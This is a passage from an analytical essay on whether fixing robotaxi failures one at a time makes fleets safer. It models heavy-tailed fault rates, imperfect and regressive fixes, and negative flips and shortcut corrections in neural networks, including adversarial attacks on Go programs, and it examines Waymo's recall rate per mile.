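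R(T) = ∫ c r^(−1−a) · r e^(−rT) dr = c ∫ r^(−a) e^(−rT) dr

Substituting u = rT moves T outside the integral. What remains inside, ∫ u^(−a) e^(−u) du, is a constant that depends only on a, and mathematicians write it as Γ(1 − a). The result is:

R(T) = c Γ(1 − a) T^(a−1)

Because a is less than 1, the exponent is negative and the rate falls towards zero as the miles accumulate. The formula is unreliable for the first few miles because it allows for faults that occur unrealistically often, but those soon disappear.

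Every failure in this model reveals a new fault, because engineers have removed all the old ones. The number of distinct faults found after T miles, D(T), is therefore the running total of failures:

D(T) = c Γ(1 − a) T^a / a

This number grows forever. A fleet can therefore keep having new failures even as its failure rate per mile falls. How fast the rate falls depends heavily on a.

| Tail | Failure rate after ten times the miles | Distinct faults found by then | Miles needed to cut the rate tenfold |
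|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 32% of what it was | 3.2 times as many | 100 times as many |
| a = 0.8 | 63% of what it was | 6.3 times as many | 100,000 times as many |

If a is close to 0, driving ten times the miles cuts the failure rate almost tenfold, about as fast as the Bishop and Bloomfield bound falls. If a is close to 1, more driving and fixing make hardly any difference. A company with a = 0.8 could truthfully say that every fix improves its cars, but it would have no realistic prospect of making them ten times better this way.

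### Why recalls can rise as cars get safer

The number of new faults a company finds in a year is the failure rate multiplied by the miles driven that year. The table below shows a hypothetical company that finds 20 faults in its first 10 million miles and then increases its total mileage tenfold each year.

| Year | Miles that year | New faults if a = 0.5 | Miles per new fault | New faults if a = 0.8 | Miles per new fault |
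|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 20 | 500,000 | 20 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 90 million | 43 | 2.1 million | 106 | 850,000 |
| 3 | 900 million | 137 | 6.6 million | 670 | 1.3 million |

In both cases the company has more failures to explain each year, even though a passenger is less likely to experience one on a given trip. The same happens when mileage grows more slowly. If total mileage doubles every year and a is 0.5, the company finds 41% more new faults each year while the failure rate per mile falls by 29%. If a is 0.8, it finds 74% more and the rate falls by only 13%.

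In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, the engineer Squair (2018) repeated a warning that if surprises are heavy-tailed, very rare ones will show up once a company runs many more cars. He took this as a reason to doubt that companies could solve driving through volume of data alone. The prediction is right, but the rate of these rare failures per mile was the same before the fleet grew.

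A fleet that stops growing would provide a better test. If it drives the same distance every year and a is 0.5, it should find 41% as many new faults in its second year as in its first, and 32% as many in its third. If a is 0.8, the figures are 74% and 67%. If the fleet kept finding new faults at the same rate, either the tail would have to be extremely heavy or the repairs would not be working as the model assumes. Waymo's fleet has grown every year, so its rising number of recalls doesn't show whether repairs are working as the model assumes. Estimating the trend requires the fleet's actual mileage.

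### What happened in ordinary software

The best-known evidence on how failures are spread across faults is Adams's 1984 study of the faults that customers had run into in IBM's mainframe software. About a third of these faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). A single customer would almost certainly never run into such a fault, but 5,000 machines running the same software would together hit it about once a year.

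Adams also found that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) uses this result to argue against judging software by its number of faults. Fixing the few common faults early brings most of the benefit, and the rare ones that remain matter much less, even if there are many of them.

Jones (2020) pointed out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that IBM's data set is tiny, but it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had usage figures because it charged customers by machine use. Most other collections list faults without usage, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them. The same is true of a list of recalls without mileage.

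Littlewood and Strigini described a "law of diminishing returns" in removing faults and illustrated it with test data from a command and control system. By its 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, nearly 12 times as long, but the estimated mean time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 units.

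Littlewood and Strigini's explanation was that common faults tend to appear first. As engineers remove them, the next fault takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. The heavy-tailed formula with a = 0.5 fits these figures well. For that increase in running time, it predicts a fall in the failure rate to 29% of its earlier level and a rise in the number of faults found by a factor of 3.4. The rate actually fell to 27%, and the number of failures rose by a factor of 3.25. These figures come from only one program, and the mean times are estimates from a statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini said they had seen diminishing returns consistently in their work.

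The IBM faults followed a similar pattern at first. Brady, Anderson and Ball reanalysed Adams's tables in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* and found that the density was about r^(−1.5) among the more frequent faults, which corresponds to a = 0.5, and about r^(−1) among the rarer ones, or a = 0. There were therefore fewer very rare faults than the pattern among the frequent ones would predict. If faults in driving software behave this way, each tenfold rise in mileage should eventually bring a bigger improvement than the last.

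Bishop and Bloomfield offered a reason for such a pattern in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (2003). To reach a faulty piece of code, a program usually has to take a particular branch at each of several decision points, so the fault's failure rate is the product of many probabilities. Products of many independent factors tend towards a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the failure rates form a bell curve. As failure rates get lower, the number of faults therefore rises, levels off and then falls. They cited earlier work by Mullen showing that a log-normal curve fits the IBM data better than the power law Adams had used.

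They also tested the idea on a program of about 10,000 lines that the European Space Agency used to configure antennas. The rates at which the program ran different pieces of its code were roughly log-normal, and 28 known faults seemed to be scattered through the code at random. If failure rates are log-normal, the bound improves to N/(√(2π) σT), where σ measures the spread of the rates. For complex software σ is typically 2 or 3, so the new bound is about two or three times lower than the old one.

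Driving failures also often need several conditions at once, as Waymo's utility pole collision did, so a log-normal pattern is plausible for robotaxis too. But these conditions come from the outside world rather than from a program's limited number of branches, and nobody has shown that the number of possible conditions levels off.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman, the engineer who criticised Waymo's utility pole remedy, has argued since 2018 that the tail of rare events in driving may be too heavy for fixing failures one at a time to work. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. Each is then tested for a billion miles, which Koopman chose because it is ten times the 100 million miles he assumes between critical mishaps.

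Suppose two driverless cars each meet a surprise about once every million miles, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. It meets each kind about ten times during the test, and with luck its engineers fix them all. The second is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. It meets about 1,000 surprises, almost all of them different, and its engineers fix every one. But 99% of the kinds remain, so the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

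The arithmetic is correct, and the model above gives the same answer. The second car would have to drive 100 billion miles before its failure rate fell to 37% of its original level. A fleet driving 200 million miles a year would need 500 years to cover that distance.

Koopman's example is more extreme than a typical heavy-tailed distribution, because all the surprises are equally rare. When faults occur at every frequency, some are always common enough to find, so each round of fixes helps at least a little. Koopman did not claim to have measured the real distribution, and in his slides he labels the real world a heavy-tailed distribution with a question mark. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he wrote that a heavy tail "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through a simple process of driving, failing and fixing.

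*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that repairing problems as they come up will never push the failure rate close to zero. Its reasoning is that the number of unusual combinations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and that fixing one does nothing for the others. This conclusion is too strong, because in the heavy-tailed model the rate approaches zero for any value of a below 1, even with an infinite supply of unrelated faults. The rate may, however, fall far too slowly for the repairs to be of use.

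A reader of the essay objected that failures aren't likely just because many are possible. Koopman's two cars illustrate this, since they start with the same failure rate although one has a thousand times as many faults. But the number of faults does affect how much each repair lowers that rate.

Another reader replied that a product only has to become reliable enough to use, so its failure rate has to fall below some threshold, not to zero. Koopman agrees on that point. In his 2026 article *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he calls the number of edge cases (rare or unusual situations) practically infinite, but says the aim was never to catch them all. He thinks companies are easily a decade away from catching enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable, if they can do it at all.

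The same reader pointed out that the big technology companies build very complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them as they come up. The essay's author answered that this software is still full of bugs, which the companies can tolerate because they rarely kill anyone. A robotaxi needs to be much more reliable than a word processor, but it doesn't need to be as reliable as an airliner. At an average of 30 mph, one critical mishap in 100 million miles is one in about 3.3 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, which is 300 times stricter.

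The most important reply is that one repair can remove many kinds of surprise. If the 100,000 surprises in Koopman's example fell into 100 failure classes of 1,000 each, and every fix removed a whole class, the car that seemed hopeless to fix would become the easy one. Each class would cause a failure once in 100 million miles, so a billion miles of driving would reveal nearly all of them. The company therefore has some control over how heavy the tail is, because broader fixes make it lighter. Koopman also recommended in his blog post working out classes of unusual situations from the ones already seen, though he thought cars would still need a way to recognise surprises they had not been prepared for.

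### What the model takes for granted

The formulas assume that engineers notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, the fleet has to drive ten times as far for them to remove the same number of faults. With a = 0.5, the failure rate at a given mileage is then about three times higher than if they had noticed every failure.

Companies can do much better by fixing faults after harmless failures than by waiting for crashes. Suppose only one failure in a hundred does any harm. A company that catches each fault at its first harmless failure makes as much progress as one that waits for harm and drives 100 times as far. After the same mileage, its rate of harmful failures will be ten times lower than the other company's if a is 0.5, and 2.5 times lower if a is 0.8. For example, any wrong damage score that Waymo's cars gave a utility pole before the collision could have revealed that fault.

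Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest that a company might argue its cars are safe because it monitors unusual situations closely and responds to near misses before a similar case causes a loss. They add that such an argument would have to address edge cases that occur together. On 19 April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs. When one event triggers the same fault in many cars, the company may have no near miss to learn from before the first serious failure, and several more failures may follow before it can respond.

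The model also assumes that faults are repaired instantly. A fleet driving 200 million miles a year covers about 17 million miles in a month. If a fix takes a month, a fault that causes a failure once in a million miles will cause about 17 more before it is fixed. For a fault that causes a failure once in 100 million miles, the chance of another during that month is only about one in six. Slow repairs therefore matter most early on, when the common faults haven't yet been fixed.

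Fixing failures one at a time also assumes that a single failure is enough to teach the system the right behaviour. This is reasonable for a rule that engineers rewrite by hand, but less so for a neural network that learns from examples. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses a small artificial network trained on one common type of situation and many rare ones. Common driving situations often have several acceptable answers, such as changing lanes or staying put, but the training data shows only the one the driver chose. In the paper's model, this variation adds noise to the training, which drowns out the few examples of each rare situation. As a result, the network needs 100 times as much data to learn a situation that is ten times rarer.

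The two tails that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work through correspond to a = 0.5 and a = 0.8. Ten times the data reduces the network's error to 56% and 79% of its previous level, whereas repairing each failure perfectly the first time it appeared would reduce it to 32% and 63%. Both researchers work for Mobileye, a company that promotes its own way around this problem, and their network is far simpler than any that drives a car. The result also assumes that situations appear in the data as often as they do on the road, but once engineers know about a failure, they can recreate it thousands of times in simulation and train on that. Still, the result suggests that just collecting more miles would improve a network more slowly than the formula for perfect repairs implies.

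Even a rewritten rule may not fix the failure, or may break something else. Littlewood and Strigini noted that most reliability growth models assume every fix works or average out the effects of bad ones. They also noted that in a safety-critical system, the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit.

Finally, the model counts all failures equally. If a fleet has ten failures in a million miles and one of them is serious, removing the faults behind five of the others halves the failure rate but leaves the danger almost unchanged. Brady and colleagues pointed out that the same mathematics applies to serious faults alone if there are enough of them. Those faults then have their own value of a, which could be better or worse than the overall value.

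*What's Hard About Long Tails?* illustrates what can happen when severity is heavy-tailed, using an insurance company whose fire losses follow a power law with an infinite average. The company learns to prevent the fires that happen once a year, then those that happen once a decade, and eliminates 95% of all fires. Its expected loss is still infinite because the rarest fires made it infinite in the first place. Readers objected that no insurer can lose more than the total value of its policies. The author accepted that losses in practice have limits and that long-tail problems mostly come from large numbers of unrelated rare events. The damage a single car can do is also limited. A robotaxi company may reach the limit of its losses even sooner, since one pedestrian's injuries were enough to end Cruise's driverless service.

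### New cities, freeways and weather

All the formulas so far treat T as miles driven in the same conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability always depends on the environment it runs in, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to use failures recorded in one environment to predict the failure rate in another.

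Brady and colleagues showed why a system can fail unexpectedly when it moves to a new environment. Testing removes only the faults that the tests trigger, and leaves as many others as the program can have and still pass. They called this a version of Murphy's law. In their experience, after a team had tested a program until failures became rare, a new tester would often quickly find several important faults, because the new tester used the program differently and reached parts of it that the first team had missed.

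A million miles on city streets can't reveal a fault that affects only closed freeway ramps. When a company expands, it has already had all its earlier miles to find the faults that matter everywhere, but it starts from zero on faults specific to the new place. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles in one city, a is 0.5, and half of its remaining failures come from local faults. It then opens in a second city with a similar set of local faults. After a million miles there, failures from local faults are ten times as frequent as in the first city, which makes the total failure rate 5.5 times as high. After 10 million miles, the total is still about twice as high.

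If the new city accounts for a tenth of the fleet's driving at the one-million-mile point, the fleet's average failure rate rises by 45%, even though no car has become worse at anything. The increase is temporary, but a company that keeps adding cities, freeways and kinds of weather can go years without its average falling. Waymo's first listed entries into freeway construction zones came five months after it opened freeway trips to the public, roughly as expected for a fleet with little driverless experience on freeways.

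A good start in a new place is only weak evidence of safety. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a system has run for a given time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By this reasoning, if the cars complete their first million miles in a snowy city without a serious failure, there is a 50% chance of a serious failure in the next million miles. Experience elsewhere should improve the odds, but only to the extent that conditions there resemble driving in snow.

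Familiar places also change as cities redesign junctions, carmakers introduce new vehicles, and police adopt new ways of closing roads. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists such changes, along with every software update, among the reasons a fleet's earlier record may no longer apply. In the model, these changes set a minimum failure rate. If changes on the roads create 40 new faults a year, and each causes a single failure before engineers remove it, the fleet will eventually have about 40 failures a year from this source, however many old faults have been removed. At 200 million miles a year, that is one failure per five million miles.

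A fleet ten times larger would encounter the same 40 faults over ten times the distance, so the rate per mile would be ten times lower. Large fleets therefore have an advantage in keeping up with a changing world, as long as they find each new fault before it affects many cars. Faults introduced by the company's own updates raise the lowest failure rate the fleet can reach in the same way.

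## Can a fix or an upgrade cause new failures?

The formulas for reliability growth assume that every fix removes one fault and adds none. Engineers who model ordinary software came to see this as unrealistic, mainly because people make mistakes when correcting software, according to *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020). Robotaxi companies have the same problem. Cruise's January 2023 release introduced the fault behind its articulated bus collision, and Waymo's August 2025 release led to the school bus failures.

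Suppose that each fix introduces p new faults on average, each as serious and as frequent as the one it removed. The original fault takes one fix, which leaves p new faults. Those take p fixes and leave p² faults, and so on, so the expected number of fixes is:

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

If each fix introduces an average of 0.2 new faults, a system with 1,000 faults needs 1,250 fixes. If the average is 0.8, it needs 5,000. If the average is 1 or more, the repairs never end, because each fix adds at least as many faults as it removes.

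Failed fixes also count towards p. If one fix in ten leaves the old fault in place and one in ten adds a new fault, p is 0.2. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) makes a similar calculation, subtracting each fix's chance of introducing a fault from its chance of removing one. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) treats imperfect repair as a reason to model software as if it had infinitely many faults.

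Imperfect repair also slows reliability growth. Faults with a failure rate of r are now removed at an effective rate of r(1 − p), so (1 − p)T replaces T in the earlier formulas. Nobody outside Waymo knows the value of p for its fleet. With p = 0.8, a fleet has to drive five times as far as one with perfect fixes to reach the same failure rate, which is expensive but may be achievable. With p = 0.95, it has to drive 20 times as far.

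### Why learned software is prone to regressions

In an ordinary program, correcting one function usually doesn't affect unrelated ones. But a neural network uses the same parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, to handle many situations. Retraining it on flooded roads changes parameters it also uses on merely wet roads.

Waymo gradually replaced many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, with fewer, larger ones, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the old arrangement "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain at scale. A large shared model can apply what it learns in one situation to related ones, which makes broad fixes easier, but it can also spread the side effects of a bad fix.

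Later stages of the software also adapt to consistent errors in earlier ones. Suppose perception always places cyclists half a metre too close to the car, and planning has learned to leave what looks like a one-metre gap, so the real gap is 1.5 metres. If an upgrade corrects the measurement and planning stays the same, the car will pass cyclists half a metre closer than before.

Training the stages together can prevent this. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which training corrections pass back through all the components, so planning can adjust to changes in perception. But one round of training can then change every component, which gives engineers more behaviour to recheck.

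Rules that used to be harmless together can also collide when a new prediction method changes their inputs, as happened at stopped school buses.

### Negative flips

A model can improve on average and still get worse at particular things. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured how often negative flips happen in image classifiers. They trained two copies of the same large network on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers each copy started from. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences were split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many.

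Real upgrades are supposed to fix more mistakes than they introduce, and the ones the researchers tried did. The table shows four of them. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Change to the classifier | Error rate | Newly wrong | Newly right | Newly wrong per newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.2% to 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 1.0 |
| Larger network | 30.2% to 25.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 0.5 |
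| More training images | 28.6% to 23.7% | 4.0% | 8.9% | 0.4 |
| Larger network and more data | 35.3% to 23.8% | 3.6% | 15.1% | 0.2 |

The last column is a rough counterpart of p. For every two of the old network's errors that the larger network corrected, it got about one image wrong that the old network had got right. These upgrades replaced the whole model, which is more drastic than most repairs. But negative flips also appeared when the researchers started the new model from the old one's parameters and trained it further.

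Penalising the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with a heavier penalty on images the old one had classified correctly, reduced the flips. For a network that was simply retrained, the penalty cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% and barely changed the error rate. When both the network and the data changed, it cut negative flips from 3.6% to 2.4%, but the new model's error rate was 27.9% instead of 23.8%, a loss of about a third of the improvement. In most tests, averaging 16 networks gave fewer flips without this loss, but it takes 16 times the computing power, which is a lot for a car's computer.

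*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to updates that make a model easier to fool with manipulated inputs. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes another training method for reducing flips.

### Patching one shortcut at a time

Negative flips show that upgrades can cause new failures, but most of those upgrades were general. Recalls are closer to experiments in which researchers correct one known weakness and check whether the others change.

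In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied shortcuts, which are cues that usually accompany the right answer in the training images but do not determine it. They pasted cars onto backgrounds, put another object beside each car, and trained a classifier to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" ones, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of the urban cars had an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% had an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appeared just as often with country backgrounds, such as fields, and country objects, such as cows. In the test images, the background and the object each matched the car only half the time.

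The researchers then tried to correct the shortcuts with a training method that gives more weight to the groups of images the classifier handles worst. The method needs labels to identify those groups, so the researchers could aim it at one shortcut or both. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost when a cue was misleading, compared with its accuracy on the usual mix of images.

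| Shortcut corrected | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 11 | 69 |
| Background | 4 | 27 | 57 |
| Object | 31 | 0.5 | 55 |
| Both | 11 | 4 | 16 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the loss from a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the loss from a misleading background. The other three methods that Li and colleagues used to correct a single shortcut had the same side effect. The researchers avoided it with a method that trains a separate final layer for each shortcut and learns which layer to rely on for each image. With this method, the losses were 2, 3 and 6 points. But engineers have to know the shortcuts in advance, which is difficult with rare driving failures.

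The last column of the table is more encouraging, because even the partial corrections helped in the worst case, when both cues were misleading. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation using a simplified model in which each cue casts a weighted vote for an answer. Suppose the object itself has a weight of 2, and the background and a watermark have weights of 3 each. If only the watermark is misleading, the correct answer wins by 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. If the classifier is then trained to ignore the background, the correct answer loses by 1, because the background had been helping to outvote the watermark. But when both cues are misleading, the same training reduces the correct answer's loss from 4 to 1. Alavi proved that in this model, correcting another shortcut never lowers worst-case accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in particular cases.

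The pattern also appeared in photographs of birds with added backgrounds and watermarks. Training a network to ignore the background reduced its accuracy on images with misleading watermarks from 97.3% to 93.5%. But its lowest accuracy on any group of images rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when Alavi corrected for both the background and the watermark.

In a less reassuring result, Alavi corrected four of eight shortcuts in a classifier of cats and dogs. The corrections did not make the classifier rely on the animal itself, and its accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on images where only the other four shortcuts could mislead it.

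Something similar could happen with closed lanes. Suppose software recognises a closure partly from cones and partly from parked work trucks, and engineers train it to ignore the trucks because the car keeps stopping for trucks beside open lanes. The software could then miss a closure where the wind has blown over some of the cones, because it no longer uses the trucks, which were a poor cue in general but had helped it recognise that closure.

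Mistakes in the corrective training data can do even more damage. In the bird experiment, Alavi pasted the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the edited images without changing the label. With only the background corrected, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Waymo generates improved versions of its cars' bad driving to use as training examples, so it matters whether those versions are correct.

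Other recent work leaves the general question open. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can push models towards unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025) tackles several shortcuts in transformers, the type of network behind most current large models, and says the interactions between shortcuts still need study.

### Repairs to Go programs

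Experiments on the board game Go tested how well a fix prevents failures other than the ones that prompted it. Programs have long played Go better than any human, but in 2023 researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The opponent generally played poorly, but it won by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group, a threat that KataGo failed to detect.

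In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had trained versions of the program on examples of the ring attack. The original opponent could no longer win a game against these versions, but after more training against one of them, it won up to 92% of games with only a slight change of strategy. The extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. Another opponent won 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

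The researchers next alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few per cent of games to the opponents it had trained against. A newly trained opponent then beat it in 81% of games, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. That opponent won only 4% of games when the program searched eight times as many positions before each move, but another opponent still won 42% against a program that searched far more. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, and the resulting program lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack.

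Human players see the variations on the ring attack as much alike and about equally easy to stop. The programs learned to stop the versions they had seen but did not learn the general principle, so each repair fixed a much narrower range of failures than the researchers wanted.

These experiments are better evidence that repairs were incomplete than that they caused new failures. The last opponent in the nine-round series could also beat every earlier version of the program, so the final repair probably did not create the weakness that opponent exploited. The program also kept its defences against earlier opponents. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to a training set large enough to retain games from all the previous rounds, which is a good reason to keep old failures in a driving system's training data.

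### How much of this applies to driving?

These percentages do not carry over to robotaxis, because a classifier labels a single photograph once, while a robotaxi has several kinds of sensor, a map and many chances a second to correct an error. A car running a release with a 5% negative flip rate on single images would not crash at 5% of junctions. Li and colleagues also built their shortcuts to be strong, and a company with hundreds of millions of miles of data can find examples in which the usual cues disagree.

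The Go results also exaggerate the problem because an opponent searches for a weakness and then exploits it in game after game, whereas roadworks aren't set up to defeat a Waymo car. The win rates therefore don't measure failures per mile. The results are still relevant because a fleet driving 200 million miles a year will meet many variations on any failure its engineers have repaired, even if nobody is looking for them.

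These mechanisms probably apply to driving software too, because it also shares parameters and learns from examples. How often they cause failures on the road depends on how many regressions the company catches before release.

### Testing and staged release

A company can tolerate imperfect fixes if it catches most of the new faults they introduce. Suppose each fix has an 80% chance of introducing a new fault, and testing catches 90% of those faults before the software reaches the public. The chance that a released fix contains a new fault is then 8%, and each original fault requires about 1.1 released fixes on average instead of five.

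Engineers usually start with a regression test suite, a set of situations they run on every new version to check that it still handles them. A robotaxi company can build much of the suite by feeding recorded sensor data from its old drives into the new software. After a recall, engineers add the failure to the suite.

The basic weakness of replay is that the recorded traffic does not react, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recorded car behind carries on as before and may drive straight through the robotaxi. Waymo therefore relies on closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond to the robotaxi. Waymo (2026) says its simulator can also create situations that its cars have not yet met on the road.

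Waymo describes its repair cycle in five steps:

1. An AI system called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same events and trains the driving software on it.
3. The new software drives in the simulator, and the Critic checks that the fix works.
4. Waymo's safety process assesses the remaining risk.
5. If the risk is acceptable, Waymo installs the software on its cars.

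*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes the fourth step, in which the company judges each candidate release by twelve criteria, including predicted collisions, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and improper stops. For collisions, Waymo compares the release with human drivers and with its own earlier releases, looking for regressions. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the review applies to safety-relevant software updates as well as to new cities and vehicles.

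Specialists report on each of the twelve criteria, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. No formula combines the results, so the board relies on judgment, but a single event has been enough to block a release. The board can also cap the fleet's mileage, divide that mileage among cities and release the software in stages, with extra monitoring at first. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described monitoring after release as a way to check the predictions behind the approval.

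If monitoring reveals a problem, a company can roll back to the previous software version. This is quick and needs no diagnosis, but it brings back every fault the new release had fixed.

As a last safeguard on the road, Waymo uses a separate validation layer to check each path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This should stop many regressions from becoming crashes. It is less likely to help when the car misreads the scene, because an unsafe path may then appear safe and legal.

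### What the tests can miss

Staged release is best at catching common regressions. Suppose a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year puts a new release on 5% of its cars for a week. Those cars cover about 190,000 miles. A regression that causes a failure every 10,000 miles will almost certainly show up in that time, but one that causes a failure every million miles has only a 17% chance of showing up. Once the whole fleet has the release, the rarer regression will cause about four failures a week.

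Averages can also hide negative flips. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo tests collision avoidance on groups of simulated scenarios and grades each group as a whole. A release could pass by doing better in ten scenarios and worse in two that the previous release handled correctly. Waymo's other reviews, including studies of individual events, may catch those two regressions. Waymo's published criteria do not include numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how large a regression it would accept.

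Waymo's three main tools (the driving software, the simulator and the Critic) all derive from the same large model. Waymo says that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework", but a critic built from the same model may fail in some of the same situations. If the model cannot interpret an officer's wave, the software may drive wrongly, the simulated traffic may react as though nothing were wrong, and the Critic may rate the driving as good. Waymo fine-tunes the three for different tasks and uses human reviewers and road data, which should reduce this risk but not remove it.

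Waymo says driverless operation reveals new situations that simulations and human supervisors "might unconsciously smooth over", and it does not claim that testing can find everything. The August 2025 release reached the public fleet despite a published process designed to catch regressions.

More testing before release would catch more regressions, but the cars would keep driving with the old fault in the meantime. For a fleet driving 200 million miles a year, a month's delay in fixing a fault that strikes once in 100 million miles leads to about 0.17 failures on average. Releasing the fix immediately would lead to as many over the same month if it had a 1% chance of introducing a fault that strikes once in a million miles and goes unnoticed. A company should therefore release fixes for common faults quickly and spend longer testing fixes for equally serious but rarer ones, unless it can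 use a scope restriction while it tests the fix.

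## Does the record show failures becoming rarer?

If Waymo removes faults faster than it adds them, its cars should fail less often per mile over time. Nobody outside the company can count every failure, but recalls, serious crashes and most of the mileage are public.

### Recalls per million miles

Waymo's cars had driven about 10 million driverless miles at the time of its first recall and 22.2 million by June 2024, according to a Verge article on Waymo's safety data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) gives nearly 100 million for mid-2025, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives 127 million by September 2025. Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The table interpolates mileage for the dates in between. Its last row assumes the cars kept driving the 3.9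 million miles a week they averaged in the spring of 2026.

| Filed | Recall | Miles by then | Recalls to date | Recalls per million miles to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Towed pickup | 10 million | 1 | 0.10 |
| Jun 2024 | Utility pole | 22 million | 2 | 0.09 |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 85 million | 3 | 0.035 |
| Dec 2025 | School buses | 160 million | 4 | 0.025 |
| May 2026 | Flooded road | 240 million | 5 | 0.021 |
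| Jun 2026 | Construction zones | 265 million | 6 | 0.023 |
| Nov 2026 | Closed lanes, police directions | 350 million | 8 | 0.023 |

The cumulative rate of recalls per mile fell by three-quarters up to December 2025 and has hardly changed since. By period, there was one recall per 11 million miles up to June 2024, one per 74 million from then until the end of 2025, and one per 45 million in 2026.

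The apparent worsening in 2026 is very weak evidence that failures became more common. If the rate had stayed the same since mid-2024, there would have been a 43% chance of at least four of the last six recalls falling in 2026. The evidence for the earlier improvement is only slightly stronger. If the rate had been constant from the start, there would have been about a 9% chance of two or more of the eight recalls falling in the first 22 million miles.

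Eight recalls are also too few to show how heavy the tail is. In the heavy-tailed model, the number of faults found is proportional to mileage raised to the power a. From the second recall to the eighth, the number of recalls quadrupled while mileage grew 16-fold, which gives a = 0.5. Starting from the third recall instead gives a = 0.7. To cut its failure rate tenfold, Waymo would need 100 times the miles if a is 0.5 and more than 2,000 times if a is 0.7.

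### Why recalls are a poor count of failures

Filing a recall is partly a choice. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had two collisions in April 2024 in which its test cars braked too hard and motorcycles hit them from behind. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's recall file, the company updated its software that year and told the agency in several meetings that neither problem was a defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was slight. It filed a recall anyway in March 2025, "in light of NHTSA's position", and NHTSA then closed its investigation. If the agency had pressed less hard, the recall count would have been one lower, though the cars would have driven the same way.

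Companies also seem to file recalls at different thresholds. Zoox filed its latest recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), 26 days after one empty car drove into heavy smoke at a fire, injuring no one. Waymo's cars had been hitting gates and chains for more than two years before it filed.

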